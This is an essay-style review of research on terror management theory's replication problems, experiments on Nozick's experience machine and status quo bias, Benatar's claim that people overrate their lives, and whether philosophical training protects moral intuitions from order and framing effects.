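Students who had written about death completed an average of 0.17 more death-related words than those who had written about dental pain (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.29). So the writing task brings death to mind, at least slightly.

That does not confirm worldview defence, because the students never rated an essay or anything else they might have wanted to defend. Writing about almost any subject probably makes related words come to mind more easily. To show that death is special, researchers would need to compare it with other subjects and show that thinking about it changes people's attitudes. Many Labs 4 measured attitudes and found little or no change.

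Rife and colleagues suggest that both results could be correct if the writing task brings death to mind too weakly to trigger worldview defence. This would reconcile the theory with the failed replications, but many of the earlier studies used similar writing tasks. If such tasks are too weak to trigger worldview defence, those studies should not have found it either.

The timing was also a problem for the theory. Students completed 0.20 more death-related words when they did the task immediately than when they read the article first, but the founders' explanation for the delay implies that they should complete more after it. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary on the study, notes that researchers added this explanation after finding effects only after a delay. It warns that ignoring the contradiction "trends toward degenerative science". The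 contradiction is not yet settled, because an earlier meta-analysis found more death-related thoughts after longer delays. The students also took part during the COVID-19 pandemic, when death may already have been on their minds.

### How a weak conclusion can last

Able researchers studied terror management theory for decades, yet the evidence for it turned out to be much weaker than it looked. Selective publication is the best-supported part of the explanation. In the first dataset, only about 2% of the effects pointed against the theory. Even if the true effect were 0.36 in every study, about 9% of studies with 28 people per group should have pointed against it by chance. Most of the missing results were probably never published, though Schimmack notes that coding mistakes could explain some of the gap.

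Flexible analysis is harder to establish. Researchers can measure several outcomes, exclude different participants or stop collecting data at different times, then report only the analysis that gave a significant result. If someone tests 20 unrelated outcomes with no real effects, the chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5% threshold is 64%. Flexible analysis probably occurred in terror management research, as it did elsewhere in psychology, but the published results cannot show who did it. One statistical check found no sign of extreme cases, although Schimmack considers it a poor detector.

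The theory's defenders could also explain a failed study by saying that it had used the wrong participants, protocol or delay, or by appealing to social norms. In *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues combined 64 results to test whether people's response to reminders of death depends on which norm they have in mind. For instance, someone who has just been thinking about tolerance might respond by becoming kinder to a critic of their country. The average effect was 0.34, again with signs of publication bias.

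Each of these explanations could be true, and researchers can test the ones they state in advance. But when researchers add explanations only after a failure, almost any result can fit the theory. The same could happen in research on cosmic purpose. If a reminder of death made an atheist more open to religion, a defender of the theory could say that religion relieves the fear of death. If it made the atheist more hostile, the defender could say that atheism was the worldview under threat.

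Michael Inzlicht, a social psychologist at the University of Toronto, has described working on a theory that later came into doubt. He has published on mortality salience, but his account is mainly about ego depletion, the idea that using willpower on one task leaves less for the next. When he first heard of it in 2002, he thought it was "such an elegant theory" and that it seemed "so intuitively real and true", he told Barss in *Ghost Effects*. He won grants for studying it and felt that it had helped him get tenure.

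In 2011, Inzlicht read a paper showing how ordinary choices in analysis could make a false result look real, and he began to doubt his early work. One of his studies had divided 42 people into four groups. He does not remember exactly what he did to get his early results, but he has "no doubt" that questionable practices shaped them. In *Reckoning with the Past* (2016), he stresses that even honest researchers can use such practices without noticing. By then, a replication with more than 2,000 people had found no ego depletion effect.

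Inzlicht defended the theory despite his doubts. In *Psychologists Have Been Wrong About Death For 40 Years* (2025), he recalls that in 2015 he "desperately tried" to save it by co-writing a paper that applied every available statistical tool. The effect was modest, tiny or nonexistent depending on the method, and the paper left open the possibility that it was real. Chen and colleagues also tried many tools, got conflicting answers and concluded that some effects were real.

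Inzlicht accused Steven Heine, a friend who co-wrote the review, of motivated reasoning. A week later, in *The Reports of Terror Management Theory's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2025), he admitted that he may have got "a little carried away" and published Heine's reply. Inzlicht's memories are some evidence about his own motives, but not about Heine's. Heine may have weighed conflicting results as fairly as he could and reached a more hopeful conclusion.

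Schimmack joked that terror management researchers now have their own terror to manage, since their theory may die before they do. As a serious explanation of why they believe the theory, this would be no better supported than Inzlicht's accusation, and someone could as easily say that Schimmack favours z-curve because he helped to create it. Many researchers may have had no special motive. A psychologist who read the journals in 2010 would have found hundreds of successful experiments and very few failures, and could have believed the theory by trusting the published results.

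## Biased judgements about what makes a life worthwhile

Philosophers accuse each other of bias too. Most people say they would refuse a life of simulated pleasure, and many philosophers take this as evidence that contact with reality matters. Critics reply that people refuse only because they prefer the life they already have. Most people also say that their own lives are good. The philosopher David Benatar thinks bias leads them to overrate their lives, but surveys have linked depression to a view he defends, that having children is wrong.

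### Nozick's experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone plugged into it would float in a tank and believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He asked whether we should plug in for life, and expected most readers to say no.

Nozick used the experience machine to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain in themselves make a life go well or badly for the person living it. If hedonism is true, life in the machine is better for us than ordinary life because it is more pleasant. Yet most people refuse it. According to Nozick's argument, they refuse because they value contact with reality, and the best explanation of why so many people value it is that it is good for us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this would fail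 as a strict proof. Most people value wealth, but it does not follow that everyone should.

The experience machine case bears on meaning in life as well as well-being, though the two are different. A person in the machine could feel that their life was meaningful while having no friends and writing nothing. If such a life would lack something, feeling that one's life is meaningful is not enough.

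*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 84% of 79 first-year students given Nozick's case preferred reality. Many had reasons that Nozick had tried to exclude. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused ignored some part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had specified that everyone else could plug in too.

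### Status quo bias and the reversed cases

Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay the same, best explains the usual refusal. A woman who turns down a new job because she likes her colleagues has a reason to stay. She would show status quo bias if, instead, she would keep whichever of the two jobs she happened to have, even though nothing that matters to her favoured it.

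Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation in 2010 by reversing Nozick's case. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and that they could now unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports three versions, which differed in what the students learned about their real life:

| Real life outside the machine | Would return to reality |
|---|---|
| No information | 54% |
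| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared above all about contact with reality, most should have left the machine, at least for a life in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that they were attached to the life they knew, real or not. He still defends this explanation, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) he adds that risk aversion may also influence the choice.

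The 13% figure is the most striking but the least informative, because anyone who dislikes prison has a good reason to stay in the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only this figure and doesn't mention the prison. The other two figures are more relevant but very imprecise. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that only 24 students answered each version. With so few people, a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure from about a third to nearly three quarters.

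If people favour whatever they already have, Nozick's version exaggerates their preference for reality, and De Brigard's reversed version exaggerates their preference for the machine. Weijers therefore wrote a version in which neither option was the status quo. In it, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and must now settle in one. Of about 80 students, 55% said the machine would be best for him, compared with the 16% who would plug into Nozick's machine.

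Not all of this difference is evidence of status quo bias, because Weijers changed several things, which he tested in stages. Rewriting the scenario to reduce irrelevant worries increased support for the machine by 16 percentage points, and asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12. Splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality, the only change aimed solely at the status quo, added another 12. In an earlier version of the experiment, this change raised support from 48% (of 93 students) to 60% (of 124), with a one-tailed p-value of 0.051.

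Even those 12 points may not all be due to status quo bias. In the final version, the students also learned that nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine and nearly all of his worst ones in reality. This is a good reason to think he would be happier in the machine, regardless of which life he is used to.

### Is it a bias to want to keep your friends?

In 2011, Basil Smith criticised De Brigard for using small samples and saying too little about how he had conducted his experiments. His more basic objection was that leaving the machine would mean losing everyone you know, so a student who chooses to stay may be holding on to something valuable. In that case, the starting point changes the answer by changing what the student would lose, which need not involve bias.

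Smith tested this with his own reversed cases, which Weijers (2019) describes in *There's No Place Like Home*. In one, people returning to reality had to start again among strangers, while in the other, reality contained a copy of everything they would leave behind. Smith concluded that a rational wish to avoid such losses explained much of what looked like status quo bias. Weijers thinks some bias would remain after allowing for this.

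Weijers later tested the importance of relationships. He asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that simulated improved versions of their favourite people, and 42% thought they should. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be out of contact either way, and 68% of them thought they should accept. Pleasure and reality were the same in both cases, which shows that many participants cared about the people in their lives.

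Whether this helps Nozick depends on what they valued about those people. Someone who stays out of the machine to be with real friends, even though simulated ones would be more fun, is not a hedonist. But most people in the second group preferred simulated friends to a real life without their old ones, so the experience of friendship may have mattered more to them than whether the friends were real. Status quo bias could also explain part of the change, because staying in reality no longer preserves their old life once everyone has gone.

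How good experiences are delivered can also affect people's choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Hindriks and Douven in which 29% of people chose the experience machine, but 53% chose a pill that produced good experiences. The pill would make people feel better without replacing the world around them, so someone who cares about contact with that world can accept the pill and refuse the machine without being inconsistent.

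Smith also argues, in *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine*, that survey tests of the experience machine are "almost worthless" because students filling in a questionnaire lack the emotions they would have if the choice were real. The opposite view is that people judge better without those emotions. If Smith is right, his objection also counts against Nozick's argument, because Nozick's readers were only imagining the choice.

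### What the experiments mean for hedonism

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, accepts Weijers's result but denies that it helps hedonists. Boris's life in the machine would be far more enjoyable than his real one, so people could recommend it because they think the extra pleasure outweighs contact with reality, even if they think that such contact is also good for him. De Brigard's figures fit this view, since far more students would leave the machine for a pleasant life in Monaco than for prison.

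To separate the two values, Rowland told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way. This time, 73 of them (90%) said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

A hedonist should think that the two lives are equally good, but Rowland did not offer that answer as an option. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious mistake. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 respondents said the choice made no difference, and that most of the explanations described reality as mattering in itself.

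Another objection is harder to answer. Even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should recommend that Boris choose reality, because he loses no pleasure by doing so and there is a 5% chance that it is good for him. Rowland's 90% could therefore include people who give reality very little weight. Nozick's original case avoids this problem by making people give up pleasure to stay in reality.

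Together, the experiments suggest that many people value contact with reality but would give it up for enough pleasure. The results weaken Nozick's argument, because the 84% who refuse his machine do so partly for irrelevant reasons. They also give little support to hedonism, which implies that contact with reality has no value of its own, because few of Rowland's participants seemed to think that.

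### Benatar's case that people overrate their lives

Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) and *The Human Predicament* (2017) that all human lives are bad. One of his arguments concerns the quality of life, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people say that their lives are good, but psychological biases inflate these ratings, so we should not trust them.
2. If we look at lives without these biases, we find more bad than good in even the best of them. This is so whether we count pleasures, satisfied desires or objective goods such as knowledge.
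3. So all lives are bad.
4. So it is wrong to create new ones.

For the second step, Benatar points out that pain, unlike pleasure, can be chronic, and that nobody would accept an hour of the worst pain for an hour of the greatest pleasure. He adds the discomforts we hardly notice, such as being hungry, tired or too hot, and the many desires we never satisfy.

Landau (2021) replies in *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives* that some lives contain very little that is bad. Even if an hour of pain counted five times as much as an hour of pleasure, a life with ten pleasant hours for every painful one would still be good overall. Landau also thinks that counting desires is misleading. Thomas Edison reportedly failed more than 9,000 times before he developed a working battery. That might count as 9,000 frustrated desires and one satisfied desire, but only the satisfied one mattered.

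Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, objects that Benatar spends much longer on life's harms than on its goods. Someone could "prove" that the Earth is mostly brown and grey by listing deserts, rocks and tree trunks and leaving out the oceans. Benatar writes that billions of people want to be richer, cleverer and better looking. Marsh answers that billions also want to see their families, enjoy a meal or listen to music, and that they do these things. He does not think his own list shows that life is good. Both optimists and pessimists should be less confident because either kind of list is easy to write.

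### Optimism, adaptation and comparison

Benatar's first step relies on three findings from psychology. The first is optimism bias, the tendency to expect a better future than the evidence warrants. People overestimate their chances of finding a well-paid job, for example, and underestimate their chances of dying in a car accident. Benatar also cites a broader tendency to remember and dwell on good things more than bad ones.

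Landau replies that psychologists usually find these illusions to be mild. If people exaggerate only a little, those who call their lives excellent probably have good or very good ones. Suppose a woman rates her life at +6 on a scale from −10 to +10, where anything above zero is good. A bias of two points would mean her life is really a +4. To prove her life is bad, Benatar would have to show a bias of more than six points, and the research he cites does not measure bias on a scale like this.

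The second finding is that people tend to adapt to changes in their circumstances. A well-known 1978 study suggested that people who become paraplegic and people who win the lottery return to roughly their earlier level of happiness within about a year. Benatar infers that people's ratings of their lives do not track how well those lives are going. Landau notes that later research is mixed and that many people do not adapt fully. Benatar has replied that even partial adaptation makes the ratings unreliable, but Landau thinks this shows only that they are imperfect.

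Marsh points out that adaptation works in both directions. If it leads people to underrate their misfortunes, it also leads them to take good things for granted, such as a long friendship or a comfortable home. So adaptation alone does not show that people overrate their lives.

It is also unclear whether adaptation is a mistake. If hedonism is true, a paralysed man who feels as happy as he did before the accident is about as well off as before, and he is right to say so. His rating is too high only if he has lost something that matters apart from how he feels. Benatar therefore needs something like Nozick's conclusion from the experience machine. Marsh draws this connection, suggesting that our minds may hide how badly our lives are going, much as the machine would.

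The third finding is that people judge their lives by comparing themselves with others. Someone who lives to a hundred seems to have done well because most people die sooner, but a hundred years might look short to a species that lived for thousands. Benatar says we are much closer to knowing nothing than to knowing everything. Landau answers that we could equally compare ourselves with worms, and that by Benatar's reasoning Warren Buffett is poor, because he owns much less than everything on Earth.

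Landau also sees a tension between the second and third findings. Winning the lottery greatly improves a person's position relative to others. If comparison strongly determined people's ratings, winners should stay happier, but Benatar's argument from adaptation assumes that they do not. Adaptation and comparison could both influence the ratings if each effect were only moderate, but then neither would make the ratings worthless.

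Landau's last reply is that these biases affect how people judge themselves, but we can also judge other people's lives, using facts such as their health and friendships. This helps correct for the optimism that makes people overrate their own health or intelligence. It helps less if everyone shares a bias about life in general, because an observer who thinks hunger and boredom hardly matter will ignore them in other people's lives too.

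Marsh grants Benatar more than Landau does. He adds that the feeling that events happen for a reason, which even some atheists report, is another possible source of comfort. He also cites research in which the average participant felt negative emotions more than a third of the time. But he argues that bias can't show that lives are bad, since a biased belief may be true or only exaggerated. For example, many drivers who think they are excellent are only average, and few are terrible.

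Marsh thinks we should take two other possibilities seriously. Many people may be unable to tell how good their lives are, and many lives may be a mixture of good and bad in which neither clearly outweighs the other. He argues that either possibility would be troubling for prospective parents if they need good grounds for expecting their child's life to be clearly good.

### Surveys of anti-natalist views

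Benatar's conclusion that having children is always wrong is a form of anti-natalism. Some opponents might suspect that people accept it because they are depressed or care little about others. Schönegger (2021), in *What's up with anti-natalists?*, tested whether anti-natalist views were linked to such traits among Americans recruited online. Participants rated their agreement with four anti-natalist statements and answered questionnaires about their mood and personality. Of the 276 participants, 82 were excluded for failing to summarise what they had read, leaving 194.

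Agreement correlated with psychopathic traits, such as low empathy and impulsiveness (0.62), depression (0.54), and Machiavellianism, a tendency to be cynical and manipulative (0.49). In a follow-up with 99 of the same people about two months later, the correlations were 0.50 for psychopathic traits and 0.47 for Machiavellianism. An earlier correlation of 0.29 with narcissism disappeared.

Meehan, Zeigler-Hill and Shackelford (2022), in *Dark personality traits and anti-natalist beliefs*, surveyed 448 American adults and divided the traits into narrower parts. The results depended on both the trait and the statement:

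| Statement | Correlation with psychopathic meanness | Correlation with psychopathic boldness |
|---|---|---|
| Having children is wrong because only those who exist can suffer | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Having children is wrong because humans do so much harm | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| People who expect their child to be miserable should not have one | 0.05 | −0.12 |

Callous people were more likely to accept the sweeping claims, but not the modest one. Meehan and colleagues found that seeing the world as dull or dangerous accounted for part of the link, although they cannot tell from their data which came first.

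The surveys have several limits. Participants were members of the public, and in Schönegger's survey they tended to disagree with the three sweeping statements. A person who scores 3 out of 5 instead of 2 is not a committed anti-natalist. None of the four statements said that lives contain more bad than good, so the surveys did not test who accepts Benatar's claims about quality of life. Schönegger and two colleagues later wrote in *Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* that the early studies, including Schönegger's, had used measures that nobody had properly tested.

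Even much better surveys would not refute anti-natalism, since a callous person can accept a sound argument. The correlations also do not show why the views and traits go together. Depression might make people more receptive to anti-natalism, or believing that all births are harmful might make them depressed. A painful life might also make someone both depressed and sceptical about the value of life, without their misjudging anything.

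Depressed people might even judge more accurately, since Schönegger cites evidence that they have a weaker positive bias than other people. If most people are too optimistic, as Benatar says, a mood that reduces their optimism could bring them nearer the truth. It could also make them too pessimistic, and we cannot tell which from a correlation. Similarly, according to the paper on the new scale, Brown found in 2020 that people who were more optimistic about future children supported anti-natalism less, but this does not refute their view either.

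In an exploratory analysis, Weijers found that people who had felt depressed more often in the past week were more willing to enter the experience machine. He had tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, so the association may be due to chance. If it is real, depression may distort people's judgement of how valuable reality is, or depressed people may have more to gain from the machine.

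### An independent standard

If a patient reads an E on an optician's chart as an F, we can show the mistake by checking the chart. To show in the same way that one side in these disputes has the distorted judgement, we would need a standard that did not depend on either side's intuitions.

To judge whether people's answers about the experience machine are mistaken, researchers would need an independent way to tell how much contact with reality adds to a life. Without one, they can still check whether people are consistent. If someone would stay in whichever life they started in, and nothing relevant differs between the two cases, something irrelevant is affecting at least one of their answers. But this check doesn't show which answer to trust. It also requires agreement about what is relevant, and Smith and De Brigard disagree about whether losing one's friends is.

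Part of Benatar's claim is easier to check. Researchers can compare people's expectations with what happens to them, and their memories of a month with how they said they felt at the time. This could show that people forget a lot of boredom and pain. To show that their lives are bad, we would also need to know how much good it takes to outweigh the bad. Dan Haybron, the philosopher who drew attention to the finding about negative emotions, doubts that someone who feels sad, angry, stressed or exhausted for a third of the day can be very happy. Someone who agreed with him about how that person felt each hour might still think the other two thirds make the life well worth having.

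## Whether philosophical training protects intuitions

Most participants in these experience machine experiments were students or members of the public, so a philosopher could accept every result and still deny that trained philosophers would answer the same way. Philosophers call this reply the expertise defence. It matters a great deal in debates about meaning in life, because philosophers there often appeal to intuitions about invented cases, such as the man who keeps exactly 3,732 hairs on his head.

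### The expertise defence

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Irrelevant factors, such as the order of the cases, sway people's intuitions, but the experiments that showed this mostly tested people without philosophical training.
2. Trained philosophers have different intuitions, which irrelevant factors are much less likely to sway.
3. When philosophers use intuitions as evidence, they rely on those of trained philosophers.
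4. So the experiments do not undermine philosophers' use of intuitions.

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that if training protects philosophers' intuitions, those intuitions must be better than other people's, not just different. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* describes a study by Maćkiewicz, Kuś and Hensel, who tracked philosophy undergraduates and a comparison group for three and a half years. They concluded that philosophy students judge famous cases differently because they have learned the standard interpretation of those cases, not because they have developed a special skill.

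Defenders often support the second premise by comparing philosophers with other experts. In *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, Rini quotes Timothy Williamson, who argues that nobody expects physicists to stop experimenting and investigate their own competence just because undergraduates are bad at experiments. Williamson thinks philosophers likewise need serious evidence before they change an established method. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that philosophers make the same mistakes as students, but it isn't evidence that they make fewer.

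### How experts acquire good intuitions

A strong chess player can sense at a glance that a move is bad. This sense is reliable because chess has regular patterns, the player has seen thousands of positions, and bad moves often lose a piece or a game within minutes. Physicists get feedback more slowly, but their measurements can also contradict their hunches.

Philosophers get plenty of practice, and their subject may have regular patterns if the same principles hold across many cases, but they rarely find out whether an intuition was right. For this reason, Weinberg and colleagues doubted that philosophical training produces expert intuition, as Rini notes in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*. Jesper Ryberg similarly argued that a chess game has a winner and a proof is valid or invalid, but philosophers can usually check a moral intuition only against other intuitions.

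Rini replies that Ryberg's standard would also rule out expertise in law, where judges test their judgements against precedents and other legal principles. It would even rule out expertise in perception, since we can check what we see only by looking again or using another sense. But perception gets stronger feedback than this suggests, because someone who misjudges a step trips. Consistency is also a weaker test than winning a game, because intuitions that share a bias may fit together very well.

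Philosophers do get prompt feedback on their reasoning, because colleagues point out contradictions and overlooked details, so we might expect training to improve their reasoning more than their intuitions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, cite some evidence that philosophers reason unusually well. In one study, philosophers did better than other people on short maths problems with a tempting wrong answer. In another, philosophy graduate students were better than schoolteachers at evaluating arguments.

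### Why the order of two cases should not matter

Suppose a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In a case called Switch, you can flip a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. In a case called Push, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path, which will kill him. Most people think it is wrong to push the man, but many think it is acceptable to flip the switch.

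Some philosophers think the two actions are equally good or bad, since one person dies and five live in both. Others think Push is worse because it uses the man's death to save the five. Whoever is right, the facts of Switch are the same whether someone reads it before or after Push. If researchers randomly assign people to read the cases in one of two orders and the two groups give different answers, the order must have affected some people's answers.

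That would be reasonable if they learned something from the first case. After reading Push, a newcomer might notice that flipping a switch also kills someone. An ethicist who has lectured on both cases for years is unlikely to learn anything from reading Push again.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented cases like these to philosophers and two comparison groups. The table shows the share of each group that rated the two actions equally good or bad.

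| | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order of the cases shifted the philosophers' answers by 19 percentage points, about as much as everyone else's. At least about a fifth of the philosophers would therefore have answered differently if they had read the cases in the other order. The true share could be higher, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. The last row covers only 91 people, so its larger shift may be due to chance.

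The shift occurs mainly because opinions about Switch are easier to change. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order affects only judgements of actions that people normally accept, and only when those actions come right after one they reject. People who have just condemned pushing the man often condemn flipping the switch too, but people who have just approved of flipping the switch still condemn pushing the man.

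### The disease case

For their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Most in both groups had PhDs, so the comparison separates the effect of philosophical training from that of a long education. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Flipping the switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the order moved the average rating from slightly good to slightly bad.

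Participants also chose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 800 people. Some read about the number of people who would be saved, and others about the number who would die:

| Wording | Safe programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/4 chance that 800 are saved, 3/4 chance that nobody is |
| Die | 600 people will die | 1/4 chance that nobody dies, 3/4 chance that 800 do |

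The two rows describe the same programmes. But among philosophers who saw this case or a similar one about a nuclear accident first, 79% chose the risky programme when the options mentioned deaths, and only 32% did when the options mentioned people saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. At least 47% of the philosophers would therefore have chosen differently if they had read the other wording.

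The psychologist David Mandel suggests that such answers could be rational. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600. The safe programme would then really look better in the first wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have mattered just as much when the scenario came second, but its effect was smaller. Experts on framing effects should also have known the numbers were meant to be exact.

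The results for order are less clear. The published percentages imply that changing the order shifted the share who rated the two boxcar cases equally by roughly 14 percentage points among philosophers and 26 among other academics. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but it is large enough that training may have helped somewhat. Philosophers showed no such advantage in the 2012 study or in their answers about the disease.

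### Delay, familiarity and specialism

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether reflection helps. They asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This group typically spent 98 seconds on the first boxcar case, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants. They were also less likely to rate the two boxcar cases equally (39% against 54%), so the instructions changed their judgements. But the order and wording of the cases influenced them as much as they influenced the other participants.

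Familiarity with the cases did not measurably reduce the effect of order either. This held for the 77% of philosophers who already knew about the trolley problem, as philosophers call this family of cases, and the main principle associated with it. It also held for the two fifths who said they had a stable opinion about them before the study and the one fifth who claimed expertise. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the cases equally in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% of other philosophers. The comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference between the groups was not significant, so we should not conclude that specialising makes the bias worse. With groups this small, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

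The results surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman. They still doubt that the order of the scenarios would sway someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote classic papers on the trolley problem, but they have found no level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

### From cases to principles

Unstable judgments about the boxcar cases would be a more serious problem if they affected people's moral theories. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. It would justify judging Push more harshly than Switch.

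Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers in the first study who read Switch before Push later endorsed this doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. Everyone also read two cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl, and the order of these varied too. Among philosophers who read both pairs in the order that encouraged them to see a difference, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% of those who read both in the order that discouraged it. The figures for ethicists with PhDs were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel interprets this as rationalization, in which philosophers let the order influence their judgements and then chose principles to justify them.

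The 2015 study did not reproduce this result. Support for the doctrine was 59% among philosophers who had read Switch first and 62% among the others. The study left out the moral luck cases and added the disease cases, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original. That is too few to refute the earlier finding, but the finding remains unconfirmed.

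They did find a related effect among philosophers. Some participants read a version in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor, so nobody touches him. Of the philosophers who read it, 32% later said it was morally better to harm someone face to face than impersonally, compared with 22% of those who read Push. Other academics showed no reliable shift. Philosophers may be more likely than other people to adjust their principles to fit their latest judgement, which is useful only if that judgement is sound.

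### Actors and observers

Tobia and colleagues tested whether moral judgments depend on who performs the action. They used a case by Bernard Williams in which soldiers are about to shoot 20 villagers but offer to free 19 if a visitor kills one. The visitor is "you" in one version and Jim in the other. If Jim ought to shoot, so should anyone else in exactly his position.

| Says the visitor is obliged to shoot | "You" | "Jim" |
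|---|---|---|
| 40 undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| 62 philosophers | 36% | 9% |

Both groups judged themselves and Jim differently, but in opposite directions. A version of Switch produced a similar reversal. Among 49 philosophers, 89% said they could flip the switch and 64% said a bystander called John could. In an earlier study of undergraduates, the figures were 65% for themselves and 90% for the bystander.

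Philosophers might think they have better motives than Jim, or a stronger duty to do difficult things. Tobia and colleagues answer that anyone who defends the results this way must show both that philosophers believe this about themselves and that it is true.

The results may be due to chance. The percentages for Williams's case come from only about ten philosophers in one group and three in the other. A later study with much more statistical power found no such effect in philosophers or lay people, and another replication also failed.

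A related experiment found that a clean smell influenced philosophers' moral judgements. That result also deserves caution because it depends on priming, the supposed influence of an incidental cue on a later judgement. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) argues that priming research has had spectacular replication failures, while the evidence for framing effects still looks very solid.

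### Five biases in one study

Horvath and Wiegmann's later study of actors and observers, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, was a preregistered test of five biases in moral philosophers and lay people. In one scenario, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making a loud noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated whether Carl should make noises "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", and others rated whether he should make noises that will result in the fisherman being killed. All participants had already read about both results.

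| What varied | Lay people | Moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the question mentioned the people saved or the person killed | Clear effect | No significant effect |
| Whether options like those in the disease case mentioned lives saved or deaths | Clear effect | Clear but smaller effect |
| How people mentally group gains and losses | Weak evidence of an effect | Weak evidence of an effect |
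| Whether an extra option made another look better | Weak evidence of an effect | Weak evidence of an effect |
| Whether the reader or someone else acts | No significant effect | No significant effect |

"Weak evidence" here means the result was significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. Averaged over all five scenarios, the effect was smaller in moral philosophers, but the difference was not significant.

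After a correction for testing five biases, the philosophers' advantage would remain significant on the disease-type case (p = 0.006) but not on the question about the shark. However, Horvath and Wiegmann compared philosophers with lay people, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared them with other academics and found no advantage on disease-type cases. The benefit may come from a long education rather than from philosophy in particular, although chance or differences in wording could also explain the conflicting results.

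Horvath and Wiegmann think their results leave room for a modest version of the expertise defence, one claiming only that ethicists resist certain biases in certain circumstances. Philosophers could not work out by reflection alone which biases those are. Most ethicists would probably expect the wording of the disease case not to sway them, since simple subtraction converts one version into the other, but that case produced the largest effect.

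An even more modest defence is that philosophers are "informed experts", who could know more about the subject of a case and so judge it better on the whole, even if its wording still sways them. *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test* (Schindler and Saint-Germier, 2022) distinguishes this from the usual claim that philosophers are "immune experts".

More evidence may come soon from a new study of philosophers' intuitions about thought experiments. Bauer (2026) announced in *Survey* in July that Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were recruiting participants for it.

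### Are survey answers considered judgements?

Philosophers do not usually build a theory on the first answer that comes to mind. Rini recalls that John Rawls wanted moral theories to rest on "considered judgements", which are confident, stable and attentive to the details of the case. On this view, philosophers' intuitions may be as unreliable as anyone's, but philosophers may be better at discarding the bad ones.

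Rini also finds it odd that question order affected philosophers at all. She expects someone who has taught the trolley problem for 20 years to report the opinion they already hold, so the order should make no difference even if they formed that opinion in a biased way. She thinks the philosophers whose answers shifted probably had no settled view, and that their answers are weak evidence about philosophers who do. She also points out that the effects in the 2012 and 2013 studies involved fewer than half of the philosophers.

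In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether their opinions had been stable before the study. Those who said yes were no less affected. Some may have been reluctant to call a professional opinion unstable, and others may have been mistaken about how stable their opinions were. The second possibility is a problem for Rini's defence, because philosophers who cannot tell their settled judgements from their passing reactions cannot leave out the latter. Rini accepts that being bad at telling the two apart would threaten philosophical practice.

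Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends the usual method in ethics by arguing that expertise with thought experiments depends on how people consider the scenarios. Spending a minute and a half on an online questionnaire is very different from writing a paper, defending it at a seminar and revising it over two years. No experiment has tested whether that longer process removes the effects of order and wording. Making participants reflect did not remove them, but this shows only that a short pause and a reminder are not enough.

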